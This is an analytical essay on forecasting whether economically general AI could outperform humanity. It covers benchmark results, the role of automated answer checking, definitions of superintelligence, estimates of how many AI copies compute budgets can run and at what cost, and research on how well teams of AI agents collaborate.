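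The low AutomationBench scores partly reflect strict marking. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version that gives credit for each objective a model completes, and Astra scores 69% on it. That score may be more relevant to an office manager if a half-finished procedure is useful, and the stricter one if it has to be undone.

Even within AI research, performance depends on several abilities. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost the same overall score, 0.663 and 0.652 out of 1. GPT-5.5 was better at turning ideas into working code, while Gemini was better at keeping its gains and recovering from changes that made things worse.

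Some general ability probably contributes to all these scores, since newer models tend to be better at most things. But a model can still be much better at some skills than others, so a forecaster can't infer an AI's ability at one kind of work from its ability at another.

### Why a reliable check makes such a difference

AI has done best mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check. Wiblin notes that METR and many others regard the amount of feedback in a field as the best single predictor of where AI will improve fastest. Developers have a model attempt a problem many times, use a program to check the attempts, and adjust the model to do more of what worked. Lean can check proofs, and tests can check software.

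A program that checks answers is just as useful after training. Suppose an AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem on each attempt, and makes 50,000 independent attempts. On average, five will succeed, and the chance of at least one success is over 99%. If a program can recognise a correct proof, it can pick one out from the failures. The AI will then almost certainly solve the problem, even though nearly all its attempts fail.

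If the check accepts 1% of wrong answers, about 500 wrong answers will pass along with the five correct ones, and somebody has to go through all of these to find the correct ones. Without any check, an answer picked at random from the 50,000 would be correct once in 10,000 tries.

Checks on paid work are often much worse than that. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI to judge projects from the Remote Labor Index. The AI accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted only 6.25%. Even if the AI accepted every project the humans did, about 65% of the projects it accepted were not good enough. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and look at it, and operating such software is one of the things AI is worst at.

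The resources needed for a check also matter. A researcher can check whether a new training method works, but each test takes a training run, whereas a computer can reject a faulty proof without any experiment. In the tests by Li and colleagues, each model averaged only about 3 to 16 scored versions per task, which may have left little room for risky new ideas.

Checkable answers don't fully explain the difference, however. AI still scores low on AutomationBench, even though a computer can check whether it has updated the right customer records. Another difference is that a mathematician needs to prove a theorem only once, whereas an employee has to get things right every day. Solving one in a thousand open problems would be a major achievement for an AI, but the same success rate would be unacceptable in bookkeeping. The models that Li and colleagues tested differed about twice as much in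 their average results as in their best ones, so a weak model's best result can be close to a strong model's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for decades, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", as Mowshowitz quotes him, which he says includes making AI better at making AI. He also thinks the proof is stronger evidence than earlier results because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. With the earlier problems, one could suspect that AI had solved only the famous ones that happened to be easy for it.

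### The first step and its converse

These results don't test the first step itself, because a counterexample would be an AI that could do every occupation but couldn't handle new problems, and no AI can do every occupation. The results do refute an assumption that makes the first step seem obvious, that all jobs and problems lie on one scale of difficulty, with everyday office work near the bottom and the Riemann hypothesis near the top. If that were true, an AI that helped to prove the hypothesis should easily make a one-minute cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company. The Remote Labor Index includes that project, and the Center for AI Safety judged Claude Fable 5's attempt unacceptable as finished work.

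The converse of the first step is that a general problem solver could do all economically valuable work. Williams raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics while struggling to plan a wedding. Such an AI would not disprove the converse, because it would not be a general problem solver. A system that could learn to solve unfamiliar problems across the full range people care about could presumably learn to plan weddings too. Proving a hard theorem does not show that a system has that range.

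The order in which AI gains abilities gives the first step some support. AI was already solving famous problems when it could do only about one freelance project in six. Unless AI loses that ability, it will still have it when it can do every occupation. We can therefore be fairly confident that economically general AI will be good at new problems whose solutions can be checked quickly and with few resources, probably much better than the human level that the first step requires.

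The 2026 results give less reason for confidence about problems without such checks. Researchers often have to judge whether a question is worth asking and whether a result means anything. An AI could score 100% on GDPval, where somebody has already defined every task, and still be bad at making these judgments.

The 2026 results also mean that a forecaster who gives economically general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 can't conclude that AI has at most a 50% chance of outperforming humanity at mathematics by then. AI might do so while it still can't do some paid work, such as planning a wedding. In the earlier example, one argument supported a 17% probability that AI would outperform humanity at problems in general. The probability could be much higher for a single field in which computers can check the answers.

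## Set the human benchmark and count the AI workers needed to beat it

One AI that solves unfamiliar problems about as well as a capable person wouldn't outperform humanity. The second step of the inference is that a developer can copy the AI, and enough copies might outperform humanity together. The number needed depends on which people the copies have to beat, how long those people have, and what tools they may use.

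### Better than anyone, or better than everyone together

The lowest bar in common use is to beat every person individually. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) sets out the five levels that Google DeepMind uses. A Level 2 system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks. Level 3 requires the 90th percentile and Level 4 the 99th. A Level 5 system "outperforms 100% of humans" and counts as an ASI if it does so across a wide range of tasks. The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English prose is compared only with that of people fluent in English.

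AlphaFold is at Level 5 for its one task because it predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists. But outperforming "100% of humans" means outperforming each person individually. If an AI designed aircraft better than any living engineer, a single copy might still need much longer than Airbus to design a new airliner, because that work takes thousands of engineers several years.

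Economically general AI only has to match a skilled professional in each occupation, which is roughly Level 2 or 3 and short of even this bar. Genewein and colleagues place a system like that, which performs at expert level across many tasks but no higher, between AGI and ASI.

A stricter benchmark is to outperform people collectively. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines superintelligence as AI that far surpasses human capabilities in all domains, "outperforming collective human expertise". The AI can be better in generality, quality, speed "and/or other measures", so one that did the same work as a team of experts, only faster, might qualify. The definition also omits the number of experts, their time and their equipment, so nobody could run the comparison without filling in these details.

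Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. It must also finish sooner, "say by a factor of 10 or more". A group of that size is comparable to a specialised research field or a large corporation. The people can come from anywhere in the world and organise themselves in whatever way works best. If one brilliant person would do better alone than any team, the AI has to beat that person.

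### Why the benchmark needs a date

People become more capable as their tools improve, so an AI that outperforms humanity one year might not the next. Genewein and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it to do the task. If that counted, no AI could ever outperform humanity. Fixing the technology at 2010 levels rules this out, because ten years would not be enough for the experts to build a superintelligence.

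Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in a comparison should have AI tools, and suggest that it may depend on the task. They would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology, since that is who would otherwise be on the road. This makes sense for deciding whether to buy the car. But when testing whether AI outperforms people, giving the people AI means partly comparing the AI with itself.

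With the 2010 date, the AI might win because of what people discovered afterward, even if it was no better at research. Suppose the problem is to correct an inherited blood disease. Scientists turned CRISPR into a gene-editing tool in 2012, so the experts would have to invent it or find another method, while the AI would have read about it during training. A fairer comparison would give the experts today's textbooks and instruments but no AI.

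Genewein and colleagues also consider a test they call "human obsolescence", which doesn't need a date. It compares the AI working alone with the same AI working alongside a large group of people. If the two do almost equally well, people have nothing left to add.

This test is harder to pass. Imagine that out of 100 research problems, people without AI can solve 20, the AI can solve 60, and people and the AI together can solve 70. The AI easily beats the people but fails the test, because their help still lets it solve ten more problems. An AI that passes should also be at least as good as humanity, since people who have an AI can always ignore it and work as they would have without it.

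Genewein and colleagues prefer the version with 2010 technology. They think the obsolescence test might be much harder to pass, because AI could make people far more capable. They also think its name is misleading, because even if people could add nothing to the AI's thinking, someone would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile. The test's practical advantage is that researchers could repeat it every year with the tools people had at the time.

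### One problem or all of them

Humanity works on many problems at once, but Genewein and colleagues' benchmark covers only one at a time. Suppose a company runs 300,000 copies of an AI, each as productive as one expert. If it assigns them all to Alzheimer's disease, they can do 300,000 years of expert work in a year, as much as 30,000 people do in a decade. If it divides them among 100 diseases, each disease gets 3,000 copies, which need 100 years to do the same amount of work, whereas 100 groups of 30,000 people, one for each disease, would finish in ten years.

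Matching total output takes far more copies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from a research group that tracks AI's growth, estimates that the world has about 30 million software engineers. Replacing their output alone would take that many copies working at human speed. Karnofsky's post on Cold Takes puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion.

"Outperforming humanity" could therefore require hundreds of thousands of copies or billions. The lower number is right for this inference because humanity's joint performance is measured on one problem at a time. An AI outperforms humanity if it would do better than people on whichever problem someone picks. But a forecaster who expects such an AI to transform every science at once needs the higher number.

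### 300,000 expert-years

The bar is easy to turn into a number of copies if the work splits perfectly:

copies needed = experts × years they work ÷ (years the AI has × speed of each copy)

If we take "tens of thousands" to mean 30,000, the experts do 30,000 × 10 = 300,000 expert-years of work in ten years. To be ten times faster, the AI has to do the same work in one year. That requires 300,000 copies working at human speed, or 30,000 copies working at ten times human speed. With 10,000 experts, it would take 100,000 human-speed copies, and with 90,000 experts, 900,000.

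The numbers above are based on copies working the same hours as human experts. An expert works perhaps 2,000 hours a year, so 300,000 expert-years is 600 million hours. A copy can run for all 8,760 hours in a year, so about 68,000 copies running non-stop could do the work in a year.

The inference also only requires the AI to do better than people would in the same time, not to be ten times faster. If the AI has the full ten years, 30,000 copies working office hours, or about 7,000 running non-stop, can match the experts' amount of work, and a few more would put the AI ahead.

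The largest assumption is that 300,000 expert-years from AI copies are worth as much as 300,000 from people. That depends on whether the copies work together as well as the experts do, and on whether the problem has parts that nobody can split or speed up. Some problems may also need one exceptional mind, just as a thousand people who can each run a marathon in four hours can't combine to run one in two. If the hardest part of a problem needs such a mind, adding more copies of a good professional won't help, and the AI has to be more capable than its definition requires.

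### How many copies could run

Karnofsky bases his estimate of several hundred million copies on two assumptions: training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and running a copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, about 1,000 times the 300,000 that the bar requires.

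Both inputs are guesses about a system that might appear around 2036. Karnofsky adapted them from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and says a later date would mean more copies. The result depends entirely on how much more computing power it takes to train the system than to run it, and that ratio may be much smaller for models like today's.

Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, allows a rough estimate of how many copies of a model its training compute could run. According to Epoch AI, it uses 32 billion of its weights for each token (a word or part of a word), and each weight takes two operations. At 35 tokens per second, it needs about 2 × 10¹² operations per second, plus extra for reading its input. Suppose that training a model like this took 10²⁵ operations. The same amount of computing could run about 140,000 copies for a year. That is about twice the 68,000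 needed, but only about 1/2,000 of Karnofsky's number.

Other versions of the argument depend less on training costs. Amodei bases his estimate of millions of copies on how large he expects computing clusters to be by about 2027. A million copies running at ten times human speed would do the work of 10 million experts, completing 300,000 expert-years in 11 days if the work could be split perfectly.

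The argument in *AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) doesn't depend on a particular number of AI workers. Ngo expects developers to duplicate an AGI because this is easy and useful, and he expects the copies to work together as what he calls a collective AGI. The copies could also learn from one another, much as people do through culture, and improve their own training.

Ngo's essay *AGIs as collectives* points out that developers may face a trade-off between training each AI to be more intelligent and running more copies so that they learn to cooperate on a larger scale. A similar trade-off complicates any count of AI workers. Suppose a new model costs ten times as much to run as the old one but does the work of 20 experts instead of one. Its owner can afford only a tenth as many copies, but together they do twice as much work.

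Whatever the number of copies is at first, it could grow quickly. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. They multiply three yearly rates:

- Hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar.
- Investment in hardware is 2.5 times as large.
- Algorithms need a third of the computing for the same result, which is worth a factor of 3.

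The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Growing tenfold a year for ten years would multiply effective compute by 10 billion, so for every copy running today there could be 10 billion, more than the number of people alive. If investment stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the cost of a fixed piece of work by a factor of at least four per year, or about a million over a decade.

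Recent data broadly support the tenfold rate. The first two factors multiply to 3.75, which is close to the recent yearly growth in OpenAI's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that this power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, from the equivalent of about 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to 1.7 million. The world's total computing power has grown more slowly, by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which has figures up to November 2026. Combined with a factor of 3 for algorithms, that is only about eightfold.

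But the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in the same year. Running agents depends heavily on how fast chips can move data, which has improved faster than their arithmetic speed. Using 4.6 instead of 2.6 gives about fourteenfold growth. The growth rate further ahead is less certain. Epoch AI reports that the computing power chip makers add each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023.

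### The count with 2026 hardware

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and about 16 million of those were running. If the total sold grew by a factor of 2.6 in 2026, it is now about 50 million.

The number of copies these chips can run depends on how much text each copy must hold in its context. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up roughly 40% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second they could produce with Kimi K2.6. The table shows these estimates divided by 35 tokens per second, the slowest speed that Epoch AI thinks users would accept.

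| Input for each request | Tokens per second, all chips | Copies at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The bottom row is the most relevant, because an AI on a long research project has to keep track of a lot of material. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow by a factor of 3.4 per year, which would raise 14 million to nearly 50 million by the end of 2026.

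That is about 160 times the 300,000 copies the bar requires. These chips could therefore run enough copies of an economically general AI even if each copy needed about 160 times as much computing as Kimi K2.6. But no one company has all the chips. OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A company with a tenth of the capacity could run enough copies only if each needed no more than about 16 times Kimi's computing, and it would have to stop serving its customers to do so.

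Counting each of these copies as one expert is a guess. At 35 tokens per second, a model writes about 1,600 words a minute, roughly ten times as fast as people talk. But it may write pages of reasoning about something a person would see at once.

No current model is an economically general AI. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. The world has enough chips to run millions of copies of today's models, but none of those copies would count towards the 300,000 yet.

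### The objection that the best performance costs the most

The calculation assumes that an economically general AI would cost about as much to run as a current model, give or take a factor of a hundred. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a reason to doubt this. METR's graphs show AI agents completing longer and longer tasks, but not how much the agents cost.

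Ord calculates an hourly rate for a model by taking a task it completes half the time and dividing the cost of running the model by the hours a person would need. Suppose one model does a two-hour task for $10 and its successor does an eight-hour task for $160. The rate has risen from $5 to $20 an hour. If the trend continued, AI might be able to do a month-long project only at a price nobody would pay.

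Ord thinks the costs may be growing faster than the length of the tasks, although he describes the evidence as moderate. A likely reason is his finding, reported in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that most of the recent gains in AI reasoning come from using much more computing each time a model runs. Unlike with training, a company has to pay for this computing again for each copy.

Failed attempts add to the cost. *Agent economics* (2026) applies another of Ord's findings, that an agent's chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer. An agent that completes a one-hour task 50% of the time completes a two-hour task about 25% of the time and a four-hour task about 6% of the time. If an attempt costs $1 per hour of task length, the average cost per success is $2 for the one-hour task, $8 for the two-hour task and $64 for the four-hour task. A person paid by the hour would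 cost only four times as much for the four-hour task as for the one-hour task.

Checking the work along the way reduces this cost. If someone checks the four-hour task after every hour, and the agent repeats only the hours that went wrong, the agent's average cost falls from $64 to $8. But the agent makes eight one-hour attempts on average, and if a person who earns $100 an hour spends 15 minutes checking each one, the checking costs $200. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a follow-up, concludes that human verification costs more than computing on complex tasks. It also considers a different model of failure, in which costs rise more slowly but still faster than a person's pay.

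These calculations apply less to economically general AI than to current agents. People are paid to check work, so economically general AI can do that too, and more copies can serve as the checkers. By definition, it must also complete long projects about as reliably as professionals do. The remaining objection is that the first AI to meet the definition might need an enormous amount of computing to do so.

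### The reply from falling prices

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues that running costs can be significant in the short run but probably won't stay high, because the price of any given level of capability falls so fast. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that prices for a fixed score on a test have fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 per year since 2023, and another that puts the factor at 13. Epoch AI has found factors from 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level of performance. Competition between sellers explains some of this fall, so the underlying cost has probably fallen more slowly than the price. The fourfold rate that Genewein and colleagues use is therefore more cautious.

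At that rate, work that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and a little under $1,000 in ten.

Ord and Epoch AI could both be right because they measure different things. METR (2026) distinguishes the score a model achieves with as large a budget as is reasonable from the cost of reaching a fixed score. The best available performance can cost more every year while the cost of matching last year's best falls sharply. METR also notes that the cost of reaching a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score at all.

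No amount of money can buy a copy of an economically general AI today, so its cost is infinite. When such an AI first appears, it will be among the best systems available, and Ord's argument suggests that it could be very expensive. After that, the price of the same level of ability should fall quickly.

The fall could be slower for a while. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold per year while supply grows 3.4-fold, and expects the price of using large models to rise. In spring 2026, the cost of renting AI chips was already up about 30% for the year. Anyone who wanted to run 300,000 copies on one problem would have to outbid companies that wanted the same chips for writing software.

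### A copy at $1, $100 or $10,000 an hour

Current models cost a few dollars an hour to run. Epoch AI calculates that $300 buys about 5 million tokens of output from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from Kimi K2.6, including the cost of the input. A copy that writes 35 tokens per second without stopping produces about 3 million tokens a day, so it costs about $7.60 an hour with Opus 4.7 and $1.50 with Kimi K2.6. Developers may pay less than their customers do, since Epoch AI guesses that running OpenAI's models costs half of what OpenAI charges.

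An economically general AI might cost $1 an hour to run if it were as efficient as Kimi, or $10,000 an hour if it had to do a huge amount of reasoning for each decision. An intermediate figure of $100 an hour is about the wage of an expert who earns $200,000 a year.

The table applies each price to the 600 million hours of work that the bar requires. The number of chips is based on a price of $2 an hour for an H100. OpenAI paid roughly that in 2025, when it reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing and used the equivalent of about a million H100s on average. The last column uses the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026, according to its president's testimony, which Epoch AI cites.

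| Cost of a copy per hour | Cost of the whole project | H100s needed to finish in a year | Expert-years that $50 billion buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $600 million | 34,000 | 25 million |
| $100 | $60 billion | 3.4 million | 250,000 |
| $10,000 | $6 trillion | 340 million | 2,500 |

If an AI worker costs $1 an hour, a large company's budget for one year could pay for about 80 times the AI work needed to beat the human benchmark. A rich university could afford a smaller project of the same kind.

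At $100 an hour, the AI copies would cost $60 billion, the same as employing 30,000 experts at $200,000 a year for ten years. OpenAI's 2026 budget would be slightly too small to pay for the work in one year at that price, but would cover it at about $83 an hour. A company could buy the copies immediately, but nobody could hire 30,000 experts in one specialised field without taking most of them away from other work.

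At $10,000 an hour, the world doesn't have enough chips. All 50 million could run 10,000 copies, which would take about seven years of non-stop running to do 300,000 expert-years of work. The human experts take ten years, so the AI would still narrowly outperform them in the sense that the inference requires, but it would use all of the world's AI computing for seven years to solve one problem.

The starting price therefore mainly affects how long AI takes to beat the human benchmark. At $10,000 an hour, $50 billion buys only 1/120 of the work. If the cost falls by a factor of four each year and the budget stays the same, the company can afford all of the work after about three and a half years. If the budget also grows, so that the company's effective compute rises tenfold each year, this takes about two years.

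Genewein and colleagues give two reasons these delays could be longer. More advanced AIs might need much more computing power than current ones, and companies might use most of the new computing power for AI research or simulations instead of running more copies. The estimates also depend on costs continuing to fall as fast as they have since 2023, which is a short record to rely on.

The third premise, that enough copies can run at an affordable cost, is therefore likely to be true from the start if a copy costs less than the professional it replaces. It is less certain under weaker definitions. At the Forecasting Research Institute's limit of five times the cost of human labour, each copy would cost about $500 an hour and the project would cost $300 billion. That is about a third of what Epoch AI expects the industry to invest in AI chips and data centres in 2026. An AI could meet Restrepo's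 definition years before anyone could afford 300,000 copies.

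## Test whether many copies combine into something greater

The count of 300,000 copies was based on the assumption that each copy adds a full year of work every year. That would be true of 300,000 cleaners working in separate houses, but researchers studying a single disease need each other's results and can get in each other's way. The fourth premise of the inference is that copies working on one problem achieve more together than they would separately. They also have to work together well enough to outperform people, who are often good at collaborating.

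### Why groups of people outdo their members

People in a group can divide the work. A surgeon who also had to give the anaesthetic, sterilise the instruments and keep the hospital's accounts would do few operations, and probably do them badly. Members of a group also know different things, so a problem that one of them can't solve may be easy for another. When people judge the same question independently, many of their errors cancel. If 100 people guess the weight of an ox, and each is typically wrong by 100 pounds in a random direction, the average of their guesses is typically wrong by only 10 pounds.

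The best-known argument for varied skills comes from a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page. They simulated problem solvers that each used their own set of step sizes to search a ring of numbers for a high value. Teams of randomly chosen solvers did better on average than teams of the best individual solvers, because the best ones searched in similar ways and got stuck in the same places. The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the paper's theorem is close to trivial and doesn't support claims about real teams. The simulation does show that a different method can help a team more than a better version of a method it already has, but it can't show how often this happens in a laboratory or a company.

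In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave various tasks to 699 people in groups of two to five, and found that groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others. The members' average intelligence predicted a group's performance only weakly. Their skill at reading other people's feelings, and how evenly they took turns to speak, predicted it better. But when Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta ran similar experiments in 2017, the members' intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. It is therefore unclear how much of a group's ability depends on how its members work together.

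### A team that beats a better worker

Imas and colleagues show with a simple example how an AI can be better than every person it meets and still lose to a team of them. A company makes a product that needs both coding and writing. Coders have a skill of 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers have the reverse. A team's competence, which determines how much each member produces at a given team size, is the harmonic mean of the members' average skills:

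competence = 2 ÷ (1/coding + 1/writing)

The harmonic mean is never far above the lower skill, so someone who excels at only one of the two tasks has low competence. A coder alone has a competence of 2 ÷ (1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, and so does a writer. A team of six coders also has a competence of 1.8. But a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks, so its competence is 5.

Suppose the company can also use an AI with a skill of 3 at both tasks. Its competence is 3, so it does the whole job better than any coder or writer working alone. But copies of the AI have the same skills, so a team of them still has a competence of 3 and does worse than a mixed human team of the same size. Imas and colleagues call the human advantage "mosaic intelligence".

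This is a good objection to inferring that an AI outperforms humanity because it outperforms the average person. It is much weaker against economically general AI, which matches a skilled professional in every occupation. If the coders and writers are skilled professionals, the AI has a skill of 9 at both tasks, and its copies have a competence of 9. To match that, people would need specialists with a skill of 17 in their own field and 1 in the other. The world's best researchers may be that far ahead of ordinary professionals in some fields, but a team would need such people for every part of the problem.

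### The best size for a team

The other quantity in the example is coordination. Better competence raises output by the same proportion in a team of any size, whereas better coordination helps large teams more. As a team grows, its members can divide the work more finely, but each of them has more colleagues to keep up with. Output per member is highest at

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

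The coders and writers have a coordination of 0.75, so their best team size is 1.75 ÷ 0.25 − 1 = 6. At a coordination of 0.96, the best size is about 43. It reaches 30,000, the number of experts in the human benchmark, only when coordination is about 0.99994.

Above 1, each new member helps the others more than the demand on their attention hurts them, so output per member rises without limit as the team grows, and there is no best team size. Imas and colleagues call such agents "supercooperative".

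Enlarging a team can still be worthwhile after output per member starts to fall. Six coders produce 29.8 units together and twelve produce 57.2. The owner of a software company would prefer two teams of six, which produce 59.5 in total, but someone with a single urgent problem might accept the loss to have all twelve work on it together. In very large teams, total output grows roughly in proportion to team size raised to the power of the team's coordination. If coordination is 0.75, a team ten times as large produces about 5.6 times as much.

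The example also includes coordinators, who have a skill of only 1 at both tasks but a coordination of 0.97. A coordinator comes last in any test that people take alone, but adding one to a balanced team of six raises the team's output from about 83 to 91. Similarly, a benchmark that tests one AI at a time can miss what makes copies of that AI useful to each other.

Imas and colleagues use the two quantities to distinguish four kinds of advanced AI.

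| Kind of AI | Skill at tasks | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal AGI | At least the average person's, but not above the best person's on every task | At least the average person's, but below 1 |
| Supercompetent AI | Above every person's on every task | At most 1 |
| Supercooperative AI | Not above the best person's on every task | Above 1 |
| ASI | Above every person's on every task | Above every person's, and above 1 |

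This definition of ASI compares the AI with individuals, so it requires less skill than outperforming large groups of experts would. Economically general AI lies near the border between minimal AGI and supercompetent AI. In the example, both work best in teams of about seven copies. Only better coordination makes larger teams worthwhile, so an AI can go from ordinary to superhuman skill at every task without its best team size changing.

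Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios follow from their assumptions, so none of this is a forecast. They call the formula for output "a little 'ad hoc'" and chose 1.75 and 0.75 to make a clear example. The example is also about producing something customers buy by the unit, whereas solving a research problem may depend much more on a few good ideas.

### What a thousand identical copies are worth

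Copies of an AI can give different answers, because language models choose words partly at random and each copy may have been given different documents. But the copies share the mistakes they learned in training. If the training data was wrong about a drug's side effects, asking another thousand copies won't correct the error.

Statisticians have a standard correction for samples that resemble each other, which Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, apply to teams of AI agents. Let n be the number of copies and r the correlation between the errors of any two of them, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Then

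equivalent number of independent copies = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If r is 0.2, then 1,000 copies count as 1,000 ÷ 200.8, or about 5. A billion copies also count as about 5, because the result cannot exceed 1/r. If r is 0.01, 1,000 copies count as 91, and the limit is 100.

Suppose each copy's estimate of some quantity is typically off by 10%. The average of 1,000 independent estimates would typically be off by 0.3%. If the correlation r between the copies' errors were 0.2, the average would typically be off by 4.5%, about the same as the average of five independent estimates.

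This correction applies when copies average or vote on answers to a single question, not when they do different parts of a job. A thousand copies that each write one chapter of a manual will produce a thousand chapters, however similar their mistakes are. When a computer can check the answers, one success is enough, so it does no direct harm if the failed copies all make the same mistake. But the copies can still all miss the same idea. If there is a 30% chance that the model can't think of the crucial step, no number of copies can raise the chance of success above 70%.

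Over a century ago, Maximilien Ringelmann found that people pulling on a rope together exert less force than the sum of what they can each exert alone, which is now called the Ringelmann effect. To look for something similar in AI, Bertalanič and Fortuna gave questions to teams of up to 30 agents. Each agent first answered alone, then saw the others' answers and could revise its own twice.

On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 debating agents gave no greater variety of answers than a single agent. They had mostly agreed before the debate began. Arithmetic word problems left more room for variety because the answer can be any number. On these problems, 30 agents with no contact gave about as much variety as six independent agents, but debate reduced this to fewer than two.

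Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried a placebo, in which the agents saw answers to unrelated questions instead of their teammates' answers. On the word problems, the placebo worked about as well as letting the agents check their own work. Most of the benefit attributed to debate therefore seems to come from reconsidering the problem.

These results come mainly from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Agreement is also good when everyone is right, so low variety is not in itself a fault. However, the separate measurements of which agents were right and wrong also showed a fixed limit on how much adding agents could help. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, only mixing models from different developers raised that limit.

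### When a team of agents does better than one

Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, team and task. Teams did up to 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis and up to 70.0% worse on planning in a game. If a single agent scored 30%, a team would score 54% in the first case and 9% in the second.

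The financial analysis split into parts that agents could do separately, while one of them assigned the work and checked the results. In the planning game, each decision constrained the next, and every kind of team did at least 39% worse than one agent. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could already do more than 45% of a set of tasks. Agents that never communicated multiplied errors by 17.2, compared with 4.4 when a central agent checked their work.

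Kim and colleagues gave a team of agents the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less computation to use. This is the right comparison for someone deciding how to use a fixed budget, but it is less relevant to a company that can afford a million copies and wants to know whether the second half-million will help.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did increase the total in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They used up to 100 agents on 12 tasks, such as writing faster code for graphics chips or translating a mathematical proof into a form a computer can check. Each agent worked for 12 hours, and a program scored every attempt. Some agents worked alone, while others shared an online forum with their team.

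On eight of the 12 tasks, a typical team of ten beat the best of ten agents working alone. On one machine-learning task, teams averaged 79.0, while the best of ten lone agents averaged 69.1. Both groups used the same number of agents for the same time, so the difference must come from what the agents shared. This is direct evidence that copies can achieve more together than the same number working separately, at least in small teams.

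Wang and colleagues found that teams of 100 agents scored lower than teams of 64 on all four tasks they tried. The best result from ten separate teams of ten beat the result from one team of 100 by between 8% and 30%. On two of the tasks, one team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents that never communicated.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best of N attempts is

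average score + spread × a(N)

where the spread is the standard deviation and a(N) is the expected highest of N draws from a standard bell curve. It is 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. On the machine-learning task, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. One team of 100 gets a single draw, and has to make up for that with a much better average.

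The same model shows why adding more lone agents eventually stops being worthwhile. Since a(10,000) is about 3.85, going from 100 lone agents to 10,000 should add about 16 points, whereas putting ten agents in a team adds 27 points to the average score.

The forum posts suggest why the big teams did badly. Agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Such copying spreads good ideas quickly in a team of ten, but it can leave a team of 100 with only one idea. Wang and colleagues point to similar findings that dense communication among people can end a group's exploration too early, and that organisations can preserve variety by keeping some groups apart.

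The evidence on large teams is limited because each size above ten had only one to five runs. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts, so a better forum might have changed the result.

### A thousand agents on one program

Teams can grow much larger when the work has many parts. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild existing programs from scratch in six hours without internet access. One program was pandoc, which converts documents between formats and has more than 100,000 lines of code. A single agent's version passed 33.89% of the tests, compared with 50.94% for 128 agents and 55.06% for 1,024 agents.

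No agent was in charge. Each chose a piece of work, announced it to the others, did it, tested it and merged it into the shared program. All the agents had the same instructions, but in the larger groups they began to specialise. Some became integrators, who combined other agents' code. An agent with finished work could contact several integrators and give the work to the first to respond.

The gains shrank as the team grew. Each doubling added an average of 2.4 percentage points on pandoc from one agent to 128, and 1.4 from 128 to 1,024. The 1,024 agents had the same six hours as the single agent, so they could use roughly a thousand times as much computing. Zhan and colleagues didn't test 1,024 agents working separately with only the best version counted, so some of the improvement might have been possible without teamwork.

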